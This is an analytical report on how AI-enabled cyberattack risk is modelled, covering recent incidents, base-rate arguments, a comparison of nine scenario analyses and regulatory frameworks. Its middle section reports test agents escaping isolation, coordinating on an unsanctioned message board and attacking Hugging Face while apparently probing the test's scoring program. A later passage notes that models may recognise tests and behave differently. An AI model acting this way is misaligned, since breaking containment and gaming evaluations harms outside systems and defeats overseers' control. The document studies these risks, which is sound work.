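In the attack on the Mexican water utility, the attacker also used Claude but did not breach the operational controls, so the case belongs on the early part of the chain, before any physical effect. The outcome alone doesn't show why the attack went no further. The utility's defences may have held, or the attacker may have lacked the skill or had no wish to interfere with the water supply. A more capable model might have changed the result if the defences held, but it would have made no difference if the attacker had no interest in the controls. Booz Allen's laboratory test, in which models reached a factory's control zone, can't show which explanation is right for this utility.

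### An attack that nobody intended

In the third incident, between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

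The test was deliberate, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target. This distinguishes the case from the Morris worm of 1988, which the Federation uses as an early example of lost control. Its creator released that worm on purpose, though it spread much further than he intended.

Most of the scenarios described so far depend on someone intending an attack, so they couldn't produce the Hugging Face incident. The Lloyd's blackout starts when a group hires programmers, and SaferAI's grid scenario starts with an institution that wants to weaken a rival. Halstead and Righetti multiply each attacker's capability by its willingness, so the product is zero if nobody is willing. Chin classifies cyber offence as intentional by definition. Even if an analyst traced each of these paths perfectly, covering the incident would require adding a scenario that doesn't depend on intent.

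Adding the event means changing several links. Account checks no longer limit access, because the developer itself is running the agents. In cyber tests, developers also often switch off the training or filters that make a model refuse. The remaining barriers are isolation, monitoring and a way to stop the agents. In this case isolation failed and monitoring was slow. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

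The threat of retaliation may restrain states from attacking a power grid, but it has no obvious effect on an agent that is trying to complete a task. However, such an agent has no reason to demand a ransom or wipe backups unless doing so helps with the task. Unintended attacks may therefore be harder to deter but less destructive on average, though a single incident can't confirm either expectation.

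An analyst would also have to base the frequency estimate on how often developers and their customers run capable agents with some route to the internet, more than on the number of criminals. To use invented numbers, if one run in a million led to an attack on an outside system, the chance of at least one attack in a year would be about 10% with 100,000 independent runs and 63% with a million. But the agents in the Hugging Face case communicated with one another, and more than half of them joined in, so treating their runs as independent would badly underestimate the chance of a large attack.

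The UK has committed £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit that will monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Federation had recommended rehearsing crises that involve AI agents, because existing response plans were written for slower attacks by people.

### Spoiled food, and no sign that AI was needed

In October 2026, hackers changed the refrigeration controls at French supermarkets. Eastern Eye reports that some units rose above 50°C and that the shops had to throw food away. A second wave of suspected attacks followed in several European countries in November. These attacks went further along the chain than the other three because they caused a physical loss.

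Nothing made public so far shows that the attackers needed AI. An attacker can take over a connected refrigerator without advanced skill if its owner hasn't changed the default password. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell, quoted by ITPro, finds it frustrating that default passwords and exposed systems are still being discussed.

Attacking equipment this poorly protected takes little skill. AI could still increase the damage by finding thousands of exposed controllers and working out how each type operates. An AI developer that tested only for advanced exploits would miss this, because AI would be scaling up an attack that people can already carry out. The harm would depend more on how many supermarkets were affected, and whether their food could be replaced before customers went without, than on how sophisticated the intrusion was.

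### Gaps in the record

In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, according to ITPro. It gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. Its Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises, more than four times the number of reports. The gap shows that many possible intrusions are never reported as attacks, but it doesn't measure under-reporting, because some alerts will have been false alarms and some organisations will have dealt with the problem themselves.

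Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. A convincing email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no record with the model's developer. AI companies can see some AI use that victims can't, but only on their own services. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign in detail because the attackers used Claude. A similar campaign that used a downloaded model might be recorded as ordinary espionage, so the share of known cases involving commercial models is a poor guide to which models attackers prefer.

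The companies that disclose these cases also have interests in how they are seen. Reporting misuse shows that a developer's monitoring works and advertises how capable its model is, but it also admits that the developer's safeguards failed. Developers therefore have reasons both to publicize misuse and to withhold it, so it would be wrong simply to discount everything they report. Independent investigation helps. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence than OpenAI's report would be alone, although the investigators still depended on OpenAI for access to what its agents had done.

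Even with more complete reporting, nobody could tell from incident records how many attacks AI added, because nobody can observe the same year without AI. Suppose a criminal group uses AI and attacks 30 companies. If it would have attacked 10 without AI, the uplift is 20 attacks. If it would have hired two more people and attacked all 30 anyway, the incident record would be the same, but the uplift would be zero and AI would only have saved the group some wages.

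According to techUK, the NCSC saw attackers use AI in real incidents, but never for a new kind of attack. Most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses, and 88% of incidents at large organisations began through flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or flaws in remote services. But if AI doubled the number of ordinary ransomware attacks, that would be a large uplift without a new kind of attack. The NCSC's finding is therefore good evidence against scenarios that need exotic methods, but much less relevant to those in which AI makes common methods easier to use.

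### The argument from base rates

In 2025 sceptics could make a strong case from the historical record. Hostile states had possessed powerful cyber weapons for decades, criminals had strong financial motives, and software had many vulnerabilities. Yet the costliest attack, NotPetya, caused losses of about $10 billion, and no cyberattack had kept a large region without electricity for days. Halstead and Righetti drew on this record to estimate the annual chance that a top-level state would release a destructive worm at only a few percent. In the 2000s the security writer Bruce Schneier had made a related point about terrorism, using the phrase "movie-plot threats" for vivid, detailed scenarios that seem likelier than they are because people can picture them.

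Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event next year from a record of past years. It adds one to the number of years with an event, then divides by the total number of years plus two. If no attack from 1998 to 2025 cost clearly more than $10 billion, the estimate for 2026 is (0 + 1) / (28 + 2), or about 3%. An analyst who proposes a much higher estimate, such as 30%, should be able to explain what has changed.

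The sceptical argument is strongest for attackers who already had the capability and chose not to use it. Their record is evidence of how willing they are to attack, and a better AI model needn't make a state more willing to black out its rival's cities. The argument is much weaker for people who were willing to attack but unable to. Lone hackers regularly released worms before 2005, then largely stopped as defences improved. If AI restores their ability, the small number of worms they have released since then is poor evidence of what they will do next.

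In 2025 it was still reasonable to doubt that AI agents could attack a real company without a person directing them. The Hugging Face incident in 2026 showed that they can, which weakens one part of the sceptical case. After that incident and the espionage campaign, "incremental" is a poor description of the most advanced uses of AI, even if it still fits most crime.

On losses, the sceptics' position has held up better. None of the AI-enabled incidents described here came close to NotPetya's cost. In the UK, the NCSC's count of cases needing support fell from 429 in its previous annual review to 337, and its count of nationally significant cases fell from 204 to 80. The drop doesn't prove that attacks became less harmful, because classification and reporting can change from year to year, and Claude Mythos appeared only in April, more than halfway through the period. But it does count against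 the expectation that AI would immediately produce a surge in serious incidents.

One year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the danger hasn't grown. If attacks costing more than $10 billion happened once every 30 years on average, the chance of a year without one would be 97%. If AI had tripled the rate to once every ten years, the chance would still be 90%. Laplace's rule is no better at detecting such a change, since another year without an attack lowers its estimate of the annual probability only from 1 in 30 to 1 in 31.

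Too few unintended attacks by AI agents have been recorded to calculate a rate. Decades of data on criminals and states don't apply to these attacks, and a count of past incidents would soon be out of date because companies keep running more agents on longer tasks. If developers published how often agents tried to leave their test environments and how often each barrier stopped them, analysts could estimate the risk without waiting for another attack to reach an outside company.

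## How to judge whether a scenario analysis is complete

The table compares nine of the main analyses, link by link. "Measured" means researchers observed the link in a test or in records of real events. "Estimated" means experts, possibly the writers themselves, gave a reasoned judgement about it. "Assumed" means the result depends on the link, but the writers took it for granted or set its value with little evidence. "Absent" means the link plays no part in the result. Where an analysis gives one total for all losses, both damage columns have the same entry.

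| Analysis | Capability | Access | Actors | Execution | Defence | Direct damage | Wider damage and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues, basket of attacks | Measured | Absent | Absent | Estimated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Measured | Absent | Absent | Measured in part | Measured in part | Absent | Absent |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, phishing network | Measured | Assumed | Assumed | Measured in part | Measured in part | Absent | Absent |
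| SaferAI, grid attack | Measured | Assumed | Estimated | Estimated | Assumed | Estimated | Assumed |
| Halstead and Righetti, worms | Assumed | Assumed | Estimated | Estimated | Assumed | Estimated | Estimated |
| GovAI, grid attack | Assumed | Absent | Estimated | Estimated | Assumed | Estimated | Estimated |
| NCSC, threat to 2028 | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Absent | Absent |
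| CyRiM, Bashe worm | Absent | Absent | Assumed | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated |
| Lloyd's, US blackout | Absent | Absent | Assumed | Estimated | Assumed | Estimated | Estimated |

Some of these marks are debatable. For example, "estimated" is generous for the execution of the Lloyd's blackout, because Lloyd's did not publish most details of the attack. The overall pattern doesn't depend on such cases. Every measurement comes from a test or experiment, and these cover capability and parts of execution and defence. For the attackers and for both kinds of damage, no row has evidence stronger than an estimate.

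The access column is the emptiest. Access doesn't apply to the two insurance scenarios, which contain no AI system, but it matters for the rest. Only the NCSC offers a judgement. It says AI-enabled tools will help more attackers break into systems, but doesn't say how many. Halstead and Righetti assume free access in their main results, although they also asked respondents about two more restrictive release policies. None of the nine analyses estimates how often a developer's safeguards stop a criminal who could otherwise carry out an attack.

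The last column combines wider losses and recovery, so it looks more complete than it is. Lloyd's estimates how long the power stays off. CyRiM assigns each infected company an outage length, but Halstead and Righetti, who examined the calculation, were unsure what those lengths are based on. Their own report includes recovery only as a cost.

### Whether the criticism still holds

Five of the nine analyses appeared, at least in their current versions, after Touzet and colleagues complained about incomplete chains. Of those five, only the worm report has no cell marked absent. The complaint therefore still applies to the field, but no longer to one of the two works they cited.

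SaferAI's grid scenario, published alongside the criticism, also has no absent cells, but it assumes three of the seven links. SaferAI's models measure capability using an AI system's scores on two public benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Only the scores are measured. Experts, some of them language models imitating human experts, then judge what a given score means for the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step and the size of the harm.

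An analyst can "cover" a link with one sentence of assumption, so coverage is a low standard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, makes a more useful complaint. Several of its authors are from SaferAI, and one of them also co-wrote the original criticism. The paper objects that scenario writers and people who produce numbers often work separately, so the numbers cover the steps that have data rather than those that matter most to the outcome. The table fits that description well, because its measurements are concentrated in the links that a laboratory can test.

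### Eight questions

A writer can check an analysis with these questions before publishing it, and a reader can use them afterwards.

1. Does the analysis name the event that starts the chain? "AI keeps improving" is a trend. "A developer publishes a model that can write exploits" is an event, and people can agree on whether it has happened.
2. Does it state every link and the kind of evidence behind it? A probability from a trial and one from the writer's intuition look the same on the page unless the writer labels them.
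3. Can each defence both hold and fail? In the Lloyd's blackout, protective equipment stops the attack at 57% of the sites. If a defence appears in a story only so that the attackers can defeat it, the analysis can't show what a better one would achieve.
4. What is the baseline, and how does the writer know it?
5. In what units does the analysis give the harm, and over what period? The percentages in the Lloyd's payments scenario could be annual or cover five years, which changes the chance of an attack more than fourfold.
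6. Does it treat dependent steps as dependent? A single capable AI agent may make every step of an attack more likely to succeed.
7. What did the writer leave out, and why?
8. What observation would show that the estimate is wrong?

Adding up the answers to get a score would be misleading. A study of one necessary step can rule out a scenario even if it leaves most of the questions unanswered. An analysis that answers seven questions well may still fail because its answer to the eighth is poor.

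### The questions applied to the worm report

Halstead and Righetti handle the baseline best and defence worst. They define their starting condition, Elite Exploit Uplift, precisely enough that anyone who ran the study it describes could tell whether the condition had been met.

Halstead and Righetti are also unusually open about their evidence. They publish their spreadsheets and simulation code, give reasons for each estimate of capability and willingness, and state their confidence in it, so readers can see where judgement enters. Their confidence is high for the willingness of lone hackers but low for that of criminal groups and states. For the most capable states, one line of reasoning multiplies a 0.4–4% annual chance of war between them by a 20–50% chance that a state at war would release a destructive worm, which gives 0.1–2% a year. For criminal groups, they start from the rate of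 attacks by lone hackers before 2005 and scale it down because there are 10 to 100 times fewer groups, which gives 2–17% a year. They then settle on 2–5%, because the groups may have different motives and have never released a worm meant to do damage on that scale. A reader who finds that argument weak can use the 2–17% range instead.

Defence is much less visible because it enters the calculation only through the damage range, which starts at $1 billion. Suppose monitoring software notices a computer suddenly scanning the whole network, and the worm stops after ten companies. Halstead and Righetti think modern software may well do this, but their damage range has no value low enough to represent that outcome.

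The analysis states its baseline and checks it against history. It uses the two billion-dollar worms since 2009 to estimate a chance of about 13% a year. But both worms relied on the same leak, so counting them as separate events makes such attacks look more regular than they were.

The unit of harm is clear, but the time periods differ. The starting condition requires 25% of lone professional hackers to succeed within three months. The first wave of the survey also covered attackers' capabilities over three months, but the second covered twelve. A hacker who fails in the first three months might succeed later. If each hacker had a fresh 25% chance every three months, 68% would succeed within a year. But the same people would tend to keep failing, so the annual figure should lie somewhere between 25% and 68%, and the starting condition alone doesn't determine where.

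The amounts are uncertain too. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of NotPetya at about $17,000 per infected computer, while the Bashe scenarios imply only about $2,600 to $2,800. They take the gap as a sign that their own extrapolations may be too high. An expected loss is also hard to compare with legal and company thresholds. An average of $1 billion a year could mean a 10% chance of a $10 billion worm or a 0.5% chance of a $200 billion one. Both events would exceed the $1 billion threshold in California's AI safety law, SB 53, but only the larger one would exceed the $100 billion that OpenAI uses. The survey question about the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage is more useful for comparison with these thresholds.

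The report estimates how willing attackers would be *if they were able*, so multiplying willingness by capability is legitimate. It is less careful about the dependence between the two parts of capability. For a criminal group, it estimates a 6% chance of developing an elite exploit and a 33% chance of doing the remaining work with one, which gives 2% for both. But the 33% applies to any group given an exploit. A group that can write its own is probably better than average at the remaining work, so 2% is probably too low. If every such group could finish the worm, the chance of doing both would be 6%.

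Halstead and Righetti list the types of attack, capabilities and outcomes they leave out, and mostly explain why. They exclude worms that only flood networks because these do less lasting harm, and networks of hijacked computers because the damage depends on which victim the attacker then chooses. They exclude physical damage because it is very hard to cause. Estimates of the cost of the whole Stuxnet operation, including the mock centrifuges on which its makers tested the worm, run to $1–2 billion. They give much less explanation for leaving worms that rewrite themselves to future research, although they accept that such worms may justify a different capability threshold, which AI might reach earlier.

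The last question is the hardest for this kind of study. Nobody can score a forecast about a hypothetical AI system unless the system appears. The baseline forecasts can be scored, but the result will reveal little. They imply a chance of about 12% (experts) or 5% (superforecasters) of a $10 billion worm in 2026, so both groups expected a year without one. The claim about the bottleneck is easier to test. A worm as destructive as NotPetya that used no elite exploit would count against it. So would another public leak of elite exploits that nobody turned into a worm, if users were as slow to patch as in 2017.

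### What regulators and AI developers ask for

Existing rules call for scenario analysis but specify little of what it should contain. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers providers of the most advanced models, who can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to Jackson and colleagues, signatories have to model and estimate systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The Code's Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" modelling but doesn't define it, and researchers haven't agreed on what it is.

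A fixed definition would soon be out of date. But without one, a developer could present a short narrative as risk modelling, and a regulator would have no agreed standard for rejecting it. Jackson and colleagues have a stake in this because some of them develop risk-modelling methods of their own, which could become the accepted state of the art.

California's SB 53 is more specific about harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, so a blackout that killed that many people would count even if it did little financial damage. Large developers must publish the frameworks they use to manage such risks. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little.

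The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, advises companies to start with the most severe outcomes, which they can identify from past attacks, expert surveys or workshops. It says each scenario should specify the attacker, the flaws the attack exploits, its techniques and stages, and the estimated impact. Companies should also state their assumptions about attackers' skills, tools and intentions, and look for bottlenecks where AI would help most. They should consider linking each scenario to a capability test, and should update the scenarios as attackers change their methods.

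The items for a single scenario cover actors, execution and damage, but not access or defence, though the guidance mentions the balance between attackers and defenders elsewhere. "Estimated impact" could mean one company's repair bill or the loss to a whole country. A developer could follow this advice closely and still produce an analysis with the same gaps as most of those in the table.

The members' own thresholds have similar gaps. Most describe a capability, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies have to judge for themselves how much help to attackers counts as "significant". The thresholds mostly concern unskilled attackers and generally omit the highly skilled ones who may be able to do the most harm. Meta describes its thresholds as outcomes, but one of them, the automated takeover of a well-protected company network, is still at the execution link of the seven-link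 chain because it does not yet involve any loss.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 16% for risk identification, the group of criteria that covers risk modelling, sorting known risks and searching for unknown ones. A company that matched the best score on each criterion in that group would have scored 47%.

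Under the criteria, a developer should describe how it models the path from a risk to a harm, and state the greatest risk it will accept as a probability and a severity. It should then choose measurable warning levels, decide which safeguards each level requires, and use the risk model to justify that those safeguards keep the remaining risk below the limit. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining that limit. Without one, even a company with excellent scenarios can't use an estimate of $5 billion a year in harm to decide what to do. Most also scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks, so their sets of scenarios may be incomplete even if each scenario is sound.

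These scores measure only what companies have published, so a developer would score badly despite having a detailed private risk model, or score well on commitments it ignores. The criteria also come from a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is one of the scorers, so the percentages measure how close companies come to SaferAI's own ideal. Stelling and colleagues do publish a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, which lets others dispute them. A high overall score can also hide a gap in one area. Anthropic scored highest, but according to Halstead and Righetti, its 2026 safety policy doesn't include cyber risk.

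### What researchers cannot yet do

Some of the eight questions have no good answer at present, however careful the writer is. The baseline may become harder to establish. Jackson and colleagues point out that as attackers use AI more routinely and less visibly, analysts will find fewer attacks they know took place without it. Researchers may then be able to measure uplift only through trials that give AI to some participants and not others. Such trials can measure how much AI helps with a task, but not how many criminals would attempt the task without it.

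Past incidents are also hard to use as a test, because sources often disagree widely about the losses. The highest estimate for the SoBig worm was 60 times the lowest, so a wide range of models would seem to have predicted its losses correctly.

Each kind of evidence has defects. AI systems may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, and developers have an interest in reporting their good results. Expert surveys take a lot of time and need a skilled organiser to limit bias. The experts also rely on test results and incidents, so their answers aren't independent of the other evidence. Researchers have no agreed way to combine the three kinds of evidence, or to choose between a fault tree, an event tree and a Bayesian network for a given risk. If two groups model the same attack with different structures, comparing their results is itself a research problem.

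Jackson and colleagues note that public databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI was involved, even when another source has confirmed it. This problem looks easier to fix than the others because adding the information would require no new theory. The information would help analysts see how quickly attackers are adopting AI, though not how much damage followed.

### The case for a simpler model

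More links don't always make an analysis better. Halstead and Righetti cite forecasting research in which simple models generally matched or beat complex ones, particularly when data were sparse. Readers can see which assumption most affects a simple model's result and try a different assumption. Each extra parameter may be correlated with the others, which amplifies errors, and gives the analyst another choice that outsiders will struggle to check. Halstead and Righetti note that the same freedom to make choices contributed to the replication crisis in science, when many published findings failed to hold up in repeat studies.

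The number of possible correlations grows quickly with the number of parameters. Jackson and colleagues calculate that a model with 5 parameters has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with 10 parameters has 45. A model with one parameter for each of the seven links would have 21 pairs. Although the worm model's formula is simple, it has 16 parameters: two capability estimates and one willingness estimate for each of five classes of attacker, plus the damage. That makes 120 pairs, and two worms and a small survey don't provide enough data to estimate that many correlations.

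But leaving a link out of a calculation hides its uncertainty without reducing it. If an analyst combines defence and damage in a single number, for example, readers can no longer see the uncertainty about defence. For the same reason, readers of the worm report can't separate the number of attackers from their willingness to attack.

The writer can avoid much of the conflict by naming every link but putting numbers on only some of them. A sentence such as "we assume that the attackers have the model without safeguards" lets readers see what the result depends on without adding a correlated parameter. The writer can add a number when there is evidence for one or when a plausible change in the link would alter the decision. The writer can also test hidden choices. Halstead and Righetti ran their simulation with two types of probability distribution and found that the median losses typically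 differed by less than 20%, so readers needn't worry much about that choice.

Another objection is that a complete chain may persuade readers that a rare event is likely. A complete chain is always a detailed story, and detail makes a story more convincing, a problem familiar from Schneier's "movie-plot threats". "Criminals use AI to find a flaw in remote-login software and shut down a hospital for six weeks" cannot be more likely than "criminals shut down a hospital", because the first is one case of the second. Many people still find the longer version more believable, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

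Multiplying the links can cause the opposite mistake. If each of seven steps has a 70% chance of success given the ones before it, the whole chain has a chance of about 8%. That figure may understate the overall risk because it covers only one route, and attackers who fail may try another. One safeguard against both mistakes is to ask respondents for the overall probability separately and compare it with the product of the steps, as Halstead and Righetti did in their survey. A large difference suggests that the chain is missing routes or that the story has influenced the respondents.

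Publishing a full analysis could also help attackers, which is why Lloyd's withheld most details of the grid attack in its scenario. But a reader can answer most of the eight questions without technical instructions. The stages of an attack, the type of evidence for each and the range of each estimate would do little to help someone break into a power company. A bottleneck is more sensitive because it shows where extra effort would help, although an experienced criminal group usually knows which step is stopping it. Jackson and colleagues favour disclosure in tiers. For example, a developer could publish the structure of its analysis and show the sensitive parts only to independent reviewers.

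### Deliberate exclusions and oversights

Every analysis leaves something out, but a deliberate exclusion is easier to deal with than an oversight because readers can disagree with it, estimate its effect or look for other work that fills the gap. Halstead and Righetti exclude harm to health because it is harder to quantify than economic loss, so a hospital administrator reading the report knows that its total is too low for her purposes. Chin defines cyber offence as intentional, which rules out attacks that AI agents carry out without anyone ordering them. A reader who accepts that definition might never notice that such attacks are missing.

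A declared exclusion is useful only if the writer states which way it changes the result. Halstead and Righetti assume that defenders gain nothing from AI, which makes the added risk look larger. They also leave out worms that rewrite themselves, which makes it look smaller. Both choices are disclosed and reasonable, but they have opposite effects of unknown size, so readers can't tell whether the final figure is too high or too low.

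A declared exclusion can also become a gap in the whole field if every analysis makes it. Halstead and Righetti left physical damage to other work, and GovAI's study of the power grid covers part of it. Halstead and Righetti also left out espionage because they considered its consequences hard to model. State-backed spies carried out the best-documented AI-enabled attack so far, yet none of the nine analyses in the table estimates the cost of stolen secrets.
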